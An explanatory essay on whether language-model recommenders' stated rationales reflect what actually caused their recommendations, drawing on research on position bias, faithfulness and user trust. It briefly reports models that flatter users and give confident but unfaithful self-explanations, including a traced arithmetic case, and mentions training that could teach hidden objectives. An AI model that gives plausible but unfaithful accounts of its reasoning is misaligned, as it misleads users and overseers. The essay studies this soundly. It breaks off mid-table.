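# Whether language models can explain their own recommendations

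## How a language model recommends and what counts as an explanation

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a particular person may want, such as films, goods or news stories, from a catalogue too large to browse. Older systems return a ranked list, perhaps with a stock phrase such as "people also viewed". A large language model (LLM), a neural network trained to continue text, can also rank items, and it can add a rationale, a sentence in plain English that gives a reason for the recommendation. Researchers disagree about whether the rationale describes what produced the recommendation or only makes a good case for the item.

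In an invented example, a prompt contains a user's viewing history (*Solaris*, *Moon*, *Arrival*, *Her*), five candidate films in this order (*Stalker*, *Heat*, *Ad Astra*, *Notting Hill*, *Mad Max: Fury Road*), and an instruction to recommend one film and give a reason. The model recommends *Stalker* and writes that the user likes slow, thoughtful science fiction.

The sentence describes the user's taste, and the viewing history supports that description. Because the sentence is given as the reason for the recommendation, it also implies that the model chose *Stalker* because of that taste. The user can quickly confirm the description but has no way to confirm that their taste caused the choice. If this model tends to pick whatever is at the top of the list, it would have recommended *Stalker* to a fan of romantic comedies too. The explanation would then be wrong about the cause even though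 it described the user's taste correctly.

Bito, Ren and He (2025) reported in *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* that LLM recommendations are highly sensitive to the order of the candidates in the prompt. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026), they measured this effect by giving three small open models lists of 25 films or books, shuffling each list 20 times and comparing the resulting rankings. They read each ranking off the model's probabilities instead of sampling text, so only the order of the list could change the result. Kendall's τ, the share of item pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently, averaged between 0.58 and 0.70, so the rankings from two shuffles of the same list disagreed on 15 to 21 per cent of pairs on average.

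They also tried several corrections for the bias, and one result counts against treating a good pick as a sign of a good reason. On the film data, with the smallest model, one correction raised the share of users with a relevant film in the top five from 55.6 to 59.2 per cent, but τ fell from 0.64 to 0.12, meaning that the recommendations depended much more on list order.

The direction of the bias also varies. In *Reasoning to Rank* (2026), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 ranked the correct product noticeably higher when it was listed first than when it was listed tenth or twentieth. The small Llama model that Bito and his co-authors tested on films favoured items further down the list. These are small or older models, and a current one may be less affected by list order, but a reader can't tell from its rationale whether it is.

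### How the model produces the title and the reason

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. Software then selects one (the likeliest, or a random draw weighted by the probabilities), appends it to the text and runs the model again. If $x$ is the prompt and $t_1,\dots,t_n$ are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is

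$$P(t_1,\dots,t_n\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{n}P(t_k\mid x,\,t_1,\dots,t_{k-1}).$$

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe recommendation this way in *Large Language Models for Generative Recommendation*. Each item is identified by a string of tokens, either a title or a code number, and the model recommends the item by generating that string. Strings of ten tokens, each drawn from a set of a thousand, can label $10^{30}$ items, so in principle a model can generate a recommendation from an entire catalogue without scoring the items one by one. In the film example, the prompt lists a few candidates and the model generates one of them, which is a more limited version that the paper calls selective recommendation.

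The title *Stalker* and the reason "slow, thoughtful science fiction" are each a few tokens of the reply. The model generates both in the same loop and never switches from choosing a film to reporting why it chose it. It produces the words of the reason because they are probable after the prompt and the title, and the text that LLMs learn from contains many examples of people saying why they like films.

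The reason may still be true. While generating it, the model has access to the internal values it computed over the earlier text, and those values may carry traces of whatever drove the choice. However, nothing in the procedure guarantees that the model uses them. The reason is also incomplete whenever the software chooses at random according to the model's probabilities. If the model gave *Stalker* a probability of 50 per cent and *Ad Astra* 40 per cent, the random draw is part of what caused the recommendation, but the reply contains no record of it.

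### What the order of the text allows

An answer-first reply gives the title and then the reason. The model generated *Stalker* before it wrote the reason, so the text of the reason can't have influenced the choice. The reason did depend on the title, since if the model had sampled *Heat* instead, it would have written a reason for *Heat*, and probably a decent one.

A reason-first reply puts the sentence about science fiction before the title. The model then computes the title from text that includes this sentence, so the sentence can influence the choice. But it may not, because the model can also use the viewing history and the candidate list in the prompt. It might still return *Stalker* if the sentence were deleted or replaced with one about car chases.

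In the remaining order, an application asks for the reason afterward in a separate call, perhaps to a different model. The reason can affect what the user thinks of *Stalker* and what they watch next, but not the pick. Its content depends on what the application includes in the new prompt. If the prompt has the history and the chosen title but not the candidate list, the model can only guess that *Stalker* was listed first.

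Yu, Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Explainable CTR Prediction via LLM Reasoning*, write the contrast as two factorisations. CTR is the click-through rate, the chance that a user clicks on an item. Let $D$ be the record of past interactions, $\hat y$ the predicted click and $Z$ the explanation. A system that explains after predicting computes

$$P(Z,\hat y\mid D)=P(\hat y\mid D)\;P(Z\mid \hat y,D),$$

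and a system that explains first computes

$$P(Z,\hat y\mid D)=P(Z\mid D)\;P(\hat y\mid Z,D).$$

Both lines are the chain rule of probability and hold for any joint distribution, so the algebra can't be used to tell accurate explanations from invented ones. The difference is which factor the system computes first. In Yu and his co-authors' system, an LLM writes one sentence about how the user will respond to an item, and a click predictor takes that sentence as an extra input. They conclude that the explanation is an integral part of the decision, not a rationalisation after the fact.

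The sentence $Z$ can influence the prediction $P(\hat y\mid Z,D)$, but this doesn't show that it does, because the predictor also uses the interaction record $D$ and may rely on the sentence heavily or hardly at all. The prompt also asks the LLM to predict the user's reaction and give a reason in a single sentence, so the predictor could use the predicted reaction and ignore the reason. Some developers go further and train models to reason before they recommend, but there too the reasoning can influence the recommendation without necessarily doing so.

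### Which system chose the film

So far the model that wrote the rationale also chose the film. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, calls such systems LLM-based recommenders. It distinguishes them from LLM-enhanced recommenders, in which a conventional model makes the recommendation and the LLM assists, for instance by turning film descriptions into numerical features.

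An LLM can also describe the choices of a separate recommender. *On Explaining Recommendations with Large Language Models* (Said, 2024), a review of the early literature, describes a study by Lubos and colleagues in which the model Llama 2 wrote explanations for three kinds of conventional recommender. In the film example, another program would rank *Stalker* first, and the LLM would be given the title and write the line about slow science fiction. The causal claim would then be about a program whose workings are unknown to the LLM unless someone describes them in the prompt.

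A more ambitious method trains the LLM to imitate the separate recommender before explaining it. In *RecExplainer*, Lei, Lian and colleagues (2023) collect outputs from a trained recommender without changing it: which item it would suggest next, how it orders a short list, and whether its score for an item amounts to a like or a dislike. They then fine-tune an LLM to reproduce those outputs from the titles in a user's history. The training labels are the recommender's predictions rather than users' actual choices, because the aim is to copy the recommender, including its errors. Finally, they ask the LLM whether it would recommend an item and why.

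The step from copying a recommender to explaining it rests on the hypothesis that an LLM that matches the recommender's predictions can also imitate the logic behind them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, found the same idea behind much of the work on evaluating explanations. They stated it as the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. This is hard to believe as a general rule, because two models could agree on a great many users for different reasons. One could pick *Stalker* because the user likes slow science fiction, and the other because people who watched *Solaris* also watched *Stalker*.

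Lei and his co-authors concede that imitation of this kind only captures the recommender's behavior from outside. Their other method gives the LLM some of the recommender's internal data. A recommender of this type represents each user as a short list of numbers, called an embedding. A small added network expands the embedding (from 32 numbers to 4,096, in their example) so that the LLM can process it like a word, and one training task has the LLM recover the user's viewing history from it. This is a real gain in access, but the scoring is less reassuring. No one has a correct explanation to compare against, so they graded each answer from 0 to 3. An answer got 0 if the LLM predicted like or dislike wrongly, and otherwise 1 to 3 for the quality of its explanation. A 3 means that the LLM's prediction matched the recommender's and the LLM gave a satisfying reason, which may still not be the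 reason for the recommender's prediction.

### Explanations that come from the mechanism

Before LLMs arrived, *Explainable Recommendation* (Zhang and Chen, 2018), the standard survey of the field, divided explanations into two types. A model-intrinsic explanation comes from a recommender whose decision mechanism is transparent. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate step or model after the recommendation, so the recommender can be a black box.

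Nearest-neighbour methods show what intrinsic means. To predict how user $u$ would rate film $i$, the system finds users $v$ with similar past ratings and averages their ratings of the film, weighted by similarity:

$$\hat r_{u,i}=\frac{\sum_v s(u,v)\,r_{v,i}}{\sum_v s(u,v)}.$$

If three neighbours with similarities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 gave *Stalker* 5, 4 and 4 stars, the predicted rating is the average weighted by similarity, 8.9 / 2.0, or 4.45. The explanation "viewers with similar taste rated this highly" describes that calculation in plain language, and anyone can check it. Without the closest neighbour, the prediction falls to 4.0.

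Matrix factorisation, a later and usually more accurate method, lacks this property. It learns a vector $p_u$ for each user and $q_i$ for each film, and scores the pair by the product $p_u\cdot q_i$. The arithmetic is just as simple, but nobody knows what the individual dimensions stand for, so telling a user "you score high on factor 17" doesn't help them. Zhang and Chen describe the Explicit Factor Model, which addresses this by tying dimensions to features that the system extracts from written reviews. For films, one such feature might be pacing, and the score would then depend on how much the user cares about pacing and how well the film does on it. The system can put the feature's name into a template sentence, which is stilted but names a quantity that went into the score.

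A post-hoc explanation can be a simple statistic, such as "70% of your friends bought this item", shown beside an item that a complicated model picked on other grounds. Zhang and Chen insist that the statistic must be true, so the explanation isn't fake even though it has no connection to the recommender. They also report how Peake and Wang scored such explanations. Peake and Wang mined rules of the form "because you watched X, we recommend Y" from a black-box recommender's inputs and outputs, then measured fidelity, the share of recommended items that the rules could also have produced. However, a rule can produce the same recommendation as the black box without reflecting how the black box arrived at it.

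Under this division, answer-first rationales and those from a later call are post-hoc, even when the model that chose the film writes them. The status of reason-first text is disputed. It seems intrinsic because it comes before the choice and influences it, but it doesn't describe the computation the way "viewers with similar taste" describes a weighted average.

### Justified, plausible, faithful

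A justification argues that an item suits a user without claiming anything about how the model chose it. An example is "If you like slow, thoughtful science fiction, try *Stalker*." This can be wrong about the user, who may have hated *Solaris*, but it can't misdescribe how the model made its choice. Said observes that LLM-written texts about recommendations tend to be justifications in this sense. "We recommend *Stalker* because you like slow science fiction" reads almost the same, but it claims that the user's taste caused the recommendation.

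Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect the reasoning the model used. An explanation can have either quality without the other. For example, "We recommend *Stalker* because it was first in the list" could be faithful without persuading anyone to watch the film.

They argue that people's opinions of an explanation can only measure plausibility, because anyone who could judge its faithfulness by reading it would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They also argue that a useful explanation need not be faithful. They imagine a system that highlights the parts of the input that supposedly mattered to its answer, but in fact highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content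 words and would do better at their task, even though every highlight would be false. The 97 participants in the Llama 2 study that Said recounts preferred the LLM's explanations to the baseline ones. By this argument, their preference is evidence only that the explanations were plausible.

Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a paper on checking explanations of models, adopts both their definitions and this graded view. The film example shows why degrees are needed. Two of the five candidates, *Stalker* and *Ad Astra*, are slow science fiction. The user's taste may well have ruled out *Heat*, *Notting Hill* and *Mad Max*, and list order may have decided between the remaining two. The rationale would then faithfully explain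 why the model didn't recommend *Notting Hill*, but not why it didn't recommend *Ad Astra*.

### Where two surveys draw the line

In 2023 Li and co-authors divided work on explainability for LLM recommenders into two kinds. The first generates reasonable natural-language explanations for the recommended items. The second tries to explain how the LLM works internally, and they judged it largely unexplored. In the methods they describe for the first kind, a typical prompt names a user and an item and asks why the system recommends the item to the user. The reference answers come from user reviews, and the usual metrics measure how much wording the output shares with them. These answers contain nothing about the recommender, so a model can do well by writing what a reviewer would say about a film's acting, without explaining how the LLM works.

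Wang et al. (2026) distinguish user-centric explainability, which tells users why they are seeing an item, from model-centric explainability, which makes the recommender's own reasoning open to inspection. They classify human-readable rationales and chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, as model-centric, on the grounds that such text exposes the intermediate reasoning process. The 2023 scheme used similar names, but explaining the mechanism there meant looking inside the model.

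The 2026 survey does warn of explanations that are persuasive but inaccurate. It attributes them to invented facts, bias concerning little-known items and forgotten details about the user, and it suggests retrieving better information for the model to use. That would catch a rationale that called *Stalker* a comedy, but not the one in the film example, where every fact is right and only the causal claim is in doubt. Jacovi and Goldberg advised treating "inherently interpretable" as a claim until someone has tested it, using the same tests as for post-hoc explanations. They were thinking of attention weights, the numbers that govern how much a network draws on each part of its input, which researchers had treated as a built-in explanation until several papers in 2019 cast doubt on that view.

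## The view that a stated rationale is a justification, useful but not an account of the model

Some researchers would treat a stated rationale as a case for the recommendation rather than a claim about what caused it. They would judge "we recommend *Stalker* because you like slow science fiction" by whether it helps the user decide about the film. Said takes roughly this position on recommendations. The most forceful argument for it is in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, by the Microsoft researcher Sarkar (2024), which concerns language models in general.

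### Sarkar's argument

Sarkar coins the term mechanismal explanation for a statement that represents facts about how a model makes its predictions, such as its structure, its training data or the calculation behind one output. This is what researchers had usually meant by explaining a model. SHAP, which assigns each input a share of the model's output score, produces explanations of this kind. The line "viewers with similar taste rated this highly" is also a mechanismal explanation when it comes from a nearest-neighbour recommender.

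He then considers a user who asks a model to explain an output, O. The model writes the explanation, E, in another run of the same token-by-token process that produced O. A mechanismal explanation would have to draw on the training data, the parameters (the numbers set during training) or the activations (the internal values computed while producing O). If the model has no access to this information while writing E, Sarkar argues, E can't reflect it. Asking for O and E in a single prompt doesn't help. The request for a reason may change the answer, perhaps for the better, but the stated reason still has no grounding in the mechanism.

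On this account, the phrase "slow, thoughtful science fiction" does not show why the model recommended *Stalker*. Sarkar finds even "justification" and "rationalisation" too generous, because those words suggest that the model reflected on what it had done. He calls such texts exoplanations because they are exogenous to, or outside, the output they appear to explain. An exoplanation may still be true, as the user may really like slow science fiction. The term means only that the text has no basis in the mechanism that produced the recommendation.

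His example of the harm is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. They had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, and it answered that they were. This is a good example of misplaced confidence but an imperfect example of an exoplanation, because the lawyers asked whether the cases existed, not how ChatGPT had come up with them. A legal database would have answered their question, but a user who wonders why a model picked *Stalker* has no similar source to consult.

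Sarkar proposes changing the interface. When a user asks for an explanation, the system would reply that "as a language model, I am incapable of explaining my own behaviour". It would then offer arguments for and against its earlier response, and say that these don't explain it. For *Stalker*, it might cite the slow pace as an argument in favour and the running time of more than two and a half hours as an argument against. Sarkar didn't test the disclaimer, but relied on experiments in related areas, including one in which guiding questions improved reading comprehension.

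### What the model can use when it writes the reason

The argument depends on the premise that the model has no information about how it produced O. This premise is reasonable for the training data and the parameters, but less so for the activations. Although the parameters shape every word of the reply, the model can't look them up and describe them.

In a transformer, the network design behind most current LLMs, every token passes through a stack of layers. Let $h_i^{(\ell)}$ be the list of numbers at position $i$ in the text after layer $\ell$. Each layer can draw on the previous layer's numbers at the same position and at all earlier ones:

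$$h_i^{(\ell)}=F_\ell\big(h_1^{(\ell-1)},\dots,h_i^{(\ell-1)}\big).$$

Suppose position $c$ is the last one before the title and the stack has $L$ layers. The model computes the probability of *Stalker* from $h_c^{(L)}$. When it writes the reason a few tokens later, it can draw on $h_c^{(0)},\dots,h_c^{(L-1)}$, the intermediate values that led to that probability. Software normally keeps what later tokens need from these values in memory to avoid recomputing it. If an application asks for the reason in a later call and sends the same model the whole original text, the model recomputes the same values, because each depends only on the text before it. If the application sends only the title and the viewing history, or uses another model, the values are no longer available.

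So the premise is wrong about activations in the ordinary case, where a model explains a choice it has just made, and "cannot" in Sarkar's title is too strong. One limit of this reply is that a layer can only draw on values from the layer directly below it. Anything computed near the top of the stack at position $c$ is therefore available only to the top layers at later positions, which have few steps left to turn it into words. A larger problem is that the model may not use the available information, or may use it and describe it wrongly. The titles in the viewing history are also available, and a model could write a sentence about slow science fiction from those alone.

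*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case in which a model seems to have given a standard justification instead of an account of its own computation. Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal computation by which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part worked like a lookup table, adding something near 36 to something near 60, and another part calculated. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying, the method taught in school. If they asked in the same conversation as the sum, the model gave this explanation even though the internal values from its computation were available to it.

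Barez and colleagues class this as an incomplete account rather than a false one. Zaman and Srivastava give that distinction more weight in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* They argue that any readable text has to compress a computation spread across the whole network, so leaving out one cause doesn't make it unfaithful. This is a fair defence of a rationale that mentions the user's taste but leaves out list order, if taste did play a part. It is harder to apply to the sum, where the model described a specific procedure and the tracing found a different one.

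A weaker version of Sarkar's conclusion still holds. Nothing in the way a model writes a rationale makes the rationale an account of the choice, so a reader needs separate evidence, for that model and that kind of task, before treating it as one. The way models are trained supports this conclusion better than lack of access does. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* repeats an earlier argument that people read text as a report on a process when training only taught the model to produce the text alongside it. A developer may reward a model for correct answers and for reasons that people like, and neither reward requires the reasons to match the model's activations. A model may still learn to describe itself accurately during training, and some researchers report that models can correctly describe parts of their own decision-making.

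### Other grounds for doubt

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) call models' explanations of themselves "highly plausible, questionably faithful". They give three reasons to doubt that the explanations are faithful. One is Sarkar's argument about access, which has the weakness just described.

Asking for an explanation can also change the decision. A model might return *Ad Astra* when the prompt asks only for a title, and *Stalker* when it also asks for a reason. The rationale could still be right about why the model preferred *Stalker* in that reply, but it would leave out one of the causes, the request itself. A developer would also learn little from it about what the system recommends when nobody asks for reasons.

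The third argument for this view is that models flatter users, invent facts and show bias, and can still give coherent reasons when they do. This seems the most serious of the three for recommenders, because a model can use someone's viewing history to give a flattering and accurate-sounding reason for almost any reasonable film, whatever led it to pick that film.

A user's viewing history doesn't settle why they watched those films. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) separates three achievements for models that account for people's decisions. A model has predicted decisions if it matches what people choose. It has generated good rationales if readers find its reasons coherent and psychologically sensible. To have explained a decision, it needs evidence that its account tracks what produced the decision, and that evidence has to rule out the possibility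 that the model merely predicts the choice and then narrates it.

In the film example, someone who watched *Solaris*, *Moon*, *Arrival* and *Her* may like slow science fiction, like films about lonely people, or live with a partner who chooses what they watch. A model could predict the next film correctly in any of these cases and still give the wrong reason for the user's choices. So a correct prediction doesn't show that even the justification's claim about the user is true.

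Wang suggests comparing a model's own account with one that a second system writes after being told only the choice. If readers find the two equally plausible and useful, their approval is not evidence that either one explains the choice. Researchers could run the same comparison on a recommender by giving the viewing history and the title to a second LLM that had no part in choosing *Stalker*, and asking it to write a reason. If users liked that reason as much as the recommender's own, their ratings would measure only the quality of the writing.

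Many researchers treat a model's stated reasoning as an account of its computation. Barez and colleagues collected the 1,000 most recent papers, up to June 2025, whose abstracts mentioned chain of thought, and had GPT-4o classify excerpts from each. In 21.7 per cent of the papers, the main method or a safety argument relied on the reasoning text accurately describing the model's computation. A further 15.2 per cent presented the text to readers as an explanation but did not otherwise rely on it. These percentages are rough because an LLM did most of the sorting, from at most 12,000 characters per paper.

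A defender of rationales might answer that people explain themselves no better. Sarkar notes that people rarely explain their behaviour in terms of neurons, and that their explanations usually work anyway. Barez and colleagues reply that in critical fields others can check a person's account against documents, that training can push a model to hide its objectives in a way people don't normally experience, and that researchers may inspect a model's activations but have no right to inspect a person's mind. These are good reasons for a higher standard in medicine or law. They have less force for film recommendations, which people accept from friends without questioning them closely.

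### What a rationale can do for the user

According to Sarkar, people mostly need an explanation to help them decide whether an output is right, whether to rely on it and what to do if it is wrong. When an AI system writes a spreadsheet formula, explaining how the formula works is much more useful than explaining the language model. For a recommendation of *Stalker*, the equivalent is a description of the film. Sarkar also favours citations that a user can follow, because they rest on an authority outside the model. A rationale that called the film slow and linked to a review would give the user something to check.

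Herrewijnen and colleagues call an explanation actionable if it can help people make better-informed decisions and act on them. They propose that models give people arguments to weigh, or put the output of technical explanation methods into plain language suited to the reader. They also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which seems to conflict with their advice to treat rationales as arguments rather than accounts of the model's reasoning. The two positions are compatible if the need for faithfulness depends on the action. A user deciding whether to watch *Stalker* needs true statements about the film and their own taste, whereas changing future recommendations requires knowing what produced the current ones.

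According to Said, methods like SHAP are meant to provide technical transparency, meaning information about the algorithm, while LLM-written justifications improve perceived transparency, the user's impression of understanding the system. His search of the literature from November 2022 to November 2024 returned 232 articles, of which only six used LLMs to explain recommendations. Two of those six included sizeable user studies.

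In the larger part of a 2024 study that Said co-wrote with Silva and others, 94 people gave their film preferences to ChatGPT. It returned films to watch and films to avoid, and the researchers compared these with random popular films. They also compared explanations that referred to the user's preferences with generic ones. Participants preferred ChatGPT's picks to the random ones. They found the personalised explanations no more effective or persuasive than the generic ones, except when the film was a random pick. That exception makes it harder to read such explanations as accounts of the choice, because the user's taste had played no part in selecting those films. For films to avoid, generic explanations often did better than personalised ones.

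The Llama 2 study by Lubos and colleagues, also from 2024, is close to the comparison Wang asks for, because its 97 participants preferred the explanations of an LLM that had not chosen the recommendations. Participants said they liked the detail, creativity and background information, which are qualities of the text and the information it contains about the item. Of the three recommenders, one used item features, another used patterns in other users' ratings, and the third used explicit knowledge about the items. The explanations were less clear for the third, which had more complicated reasons.

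Both studies mainly measured people's opinions of the explanations. A smaller study by Hendrawan and colleagues, which Said also reviews, measured what people did. In it, 23 people used a search system that helps students find a faculty adviser, and they could edit the topics listed in their profiles. Those who opened LLM-written explanations of the topics, especially of how one topic related to another, made more careful changes to their profiles. This is closer to the practical benefit Sarkar has in mind. But the participants chose whether to open the explanations, and those who did may have been keener and edited more carefully anyway.

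More recent work measures whether people decide correctly, though on other tasks. In *LLM4Trust (2026)*, 20 volunteers answered 12 questions that asked them to evaluate trust, with and without an LLM's step-by-step explanation. With the explanations, their accuracy improved by 29 per cent and their confidence by 25 per cent. An experiment like this can't show whether explanations inform people or merely convince them unless some of the explanations support wrong answers. If they all support the right answer, people who just believe what they read will also score better.

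### When the answer is wrong

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates eight problems each from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but generally not enough to solve the problems. They earned a bonus for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

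Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw either R1's full reasoning text, a summary of it, an explanation arguing that the answer was right, or an explanation arguing both for and against the answer. Half the answers were wrong, so the share of wrong answers accepted in the table below is calculated from the published accuracy and the share of right answers accepted.

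| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Full reasoning text | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of reasoning text | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text and one-sided explanations make people accept answers whether or not they are right, but their data support a weaker conclusion. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 14 percentage points and of wrong ones by 5. With about 100 wrong answers per group, a 5-point difference could easily be due to chance. They also state in their introduction that explanations increased false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Yet that share was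 highest, at 47.3 per cent, in the group that saw no explanation. The explanations seem to have carried some information about which answers were right, though not much, since nobody's accuracy rose far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Showing one group arguments on both sides came close to testing Sarkar's proposal, though without the disclaimer. That group accepted the fewest wrong answers, with false trust of 40.9 per cent. Its overall accuracy matched that of the group that read the full reasoning text, which accepted more right and wrong answers. This mildly supports showing users the case against a recommendation as well as the case for it, though a shop has an obvious motive not to.

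On perceived transparency, they also found that participants rated the reasoning text and its summaries as the least helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer. Participants gave higher ratings to explanations that a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote after seeing R1's answers, though it had taken no part in producing them. R1's reasoning text may not accurately describe R1's computation, but R1 did at least write it before giving the answer.

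In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) turned to common sense, which requires no special expertise. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks and used the correct answer and one wrong answer for each. One question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer is the bedroom. GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against each answer. The researchers then collected 3,000 plausibility ratings of the answers, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), and compared them with earlier ratings of the same answers without any argument.

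An argument for an answer raised the average rating of wrong answers by 0.47 points on one benchmark and 0.45 on the other, but lowered the average rating of correct answers by 0.26 and 0.44. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing that an obvious answer is plausible leads readers to think it is merely plausible. Arguments against an answer had a larger effect, lowering the ratings of correct answers by more than a point on both benchmarks. If the pattern holds for films, a rationale would help poor recommendations most and might slightly hurt obviously good ones. This is only a guess, because no one in the experiment was choosing a film, but it is consistent with the result for random films in the study by Silva and colleagues.

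Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, reported that more than 200 participants trusted wrong answers with deliberately persuasive explanations almost as much as correct answers with ordinary ones. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite this result and the one from Palta and colleagues as evidence that people find models' explanations of themselves persuasive even when the model is wrong. That goes further than either experiment tested, because in both the researchers picked the answer and asked for a text supporting it. The experiments show that an LLM can argue well for a wrong answer, but not how often it does so when it explains its own mistake. The exam study comes closer to measuring that, because R1's mistakes were real.

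Film recommendations differ from all these tasks in that the user can check part of the rationale, which favours the justification view. Palod and colleagues deliberately chose people who couldn't check the answers, whereas a user knows whether they enjoyed *Solaris* and can dismiss a rationale that gets this wrong. They are less able to judge the description of *Stalker*, since they haven't seen it. A persuasive but inaccurate description could waste their evening, and a similar description of a loan or a medicine could do them much more harm.

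### Where a justification is not enough

Some people need to know what caused a recommendation, and a good case for the item is no substitute. Liao and Vaughan (2023), in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, distinguish a functional understanding of what a system can do from a mechanistic understanding of how it works, and argue that the right one depends on who is asking and what they want to achieve. For example, a user who is tired of slow science fiction might conclude from the rationale for *Stalker* that they should remove *Solaris* and *Moon* from their viewing history. If the model picked *Stalker* because it came first in the list, removing them may change nothing.

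A developer who reads a thousand such rationales could be misled in the same way. Each might be sensible and refer to the right user's history, even if the system favoured whichever film came first. A film distributor who wants to know why its titles never appear would learn nothing from the rationales, because the system writes them only for the films it recommends.

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires this more general kind of information. Online platforms must set out in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options users have to modify or influence them. They must give at least the criteria that matter most in determining what the system suggests, and the reasons for their relative importance. A platform that offers several ways of ranking must also let users switch between them at any time, directly from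 the part of the interface that shows the ranked content.

A rationale for a single item doesn't give an account of the model, even when it is accurate. "Because you like slow science fiction" gives one criterion for one choice, but not how heavily the model weighs taste against popularity, recency or a commercial arrangement. It also gives the user no setting to change. Collecting rationales for thousands of recommendations would help only if the model mentioned the other criteria whenever they affected the result, and the platform would have to measure the recommender itself to check this.

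## The view that reasons written before the choice are part of how it is made

Sarkar's argument is about a model that produces an answer and then explains where it came from. A reason-first recommender doesn't have to do this, because it writes the sentence about slow, thoughtful science fiction before it computes the title. Developers of such recommenders conclude that the rationale helps produce the recommendation.

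This argument requires only that the model use what it has written, not that it have insight into its own workings. Researchers can test whether the model uses its written reason by changing that reason and seeing whether the recommended title changes.

### Two routes to the same film

Let $x$ be the prompt, with the viewing history and the five candidates, let $z$ be a reasoning text and let $i$ be a film. The probability that a reason-first model recommends $i$ is

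$$P(i\mid x)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid x)\,P(i\mid x,z).$$

Here $P(z\mid x)$ is the chance that the model writes text $z$ after the prompt $x$, and $P(i\mid x,z)$ is the chance that it then picks film $i$, given the prompt and the text. The sum runs over every text the model could write.

Suppose the model could write only two texts. It writes "likes slow, thoughtful science fiction" with probability 0.7 and "likes stories about lonely people" with probability 0.3. It picks *Stalker* with probability 0.6 after the first text and 0.2 after the second. The overall probability of *Stalker* is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.48.

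A researcher can measure the effect of the text by keeping the prompt fixed and swapping the text. Replacing the sentence about science fiction with the one about loneliness lowers the probability of *Stalker* from 0.6 to 0.2, so the text has a large effect. The researcher can measure the prompt's effect outside the text by keeping the sentence fixed and changing the prompt, for example by moving *Stalker* from the top of the list to the bottom. If the probability falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the effect can't have come through the sentence, because the sentence stayed the same.

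When the model writes a fresh text for the changed prompt $x'$, both routes operate at once, and the total change splits into two parts:

$$P(i\mid x)-P(i\mid x')=\underbrace{\sum_z\big[P(z\mid x)-P(z\mid x')\big]P(i\mid x,z)}_{\text{through the text}}+\underbrace{\sum_z P(z\mid x')\big[P(i\mid x,z)-P(i\mid x',z)\big]}_{\text{around the text}}$$

Suppose that with *Stalker* at the bottom of the list, the model writes the science-fiction sentence with probability 0.6 instead of 0.7, and picks *Stalker* with probability 0.3 after that sentence and 0.1 after the other one. The overall probability of picking *Stalker* is now 0.22, a fall of 0.26. Only 0.04 of that fall comes from the change in how often the model writes each sentence. The other 0.22 comes from list order affecting the choice directly. In this example the rationale is a cause of the recommendation, but list order also has a large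 effect that no reader of the rationale would suspect.

A swap also doesn't show which words changed the recommendation. If the text said "this user would love *Stalker*, because they like slow science fiction", the model might copy the title without using the reason.

### How SK Telecom trained its recommender

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy LLM-Based Recommendation via Rationale Integration*, describe LLM-Rec, a recommender from the South Korean phone company SK Telecom that writes its reason before recommending an item. To get training rationales, they gave GPT-4o a customer's purchase history and the item the customer bought next, and had it explain why that purchase fitted the history. GPT-4o also flagged incoherent explanations, which the researchers dropped. This probably removed many gifts and one-off purchases, so that purchases follow from a customer's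 history more often in the training data than in reality.

They then fine-tuned small versions of Google's Gemma 3 to infer the customer's preferences, write a rationale inside "think" tags and put the recommended item inside "item" tags. The tags let a shop's software extract the item and show or hide the rationale.

The test data came from Amazon reviews of groceries (11,334 customers and 6,149 items) and office products (11,810 customers and 8,965 items), although the abstract names fashion and scientific goods instead. The researchers hid each customer's last purchase and had the model find it among other items. In the table, hit rate is the percentage of customers whose purchase the model ranked first or in the top five, and NDCG@5 also gives more credit for a higher place in the top five. S-DPO trains an LLM to prefer the right item to several wrong ones, without rationales.

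| Data and measure | LLM-Rec | S-DPO | Best conventional score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries, hit rate at 1 | 6.83 | 6.57 | 3.08 |
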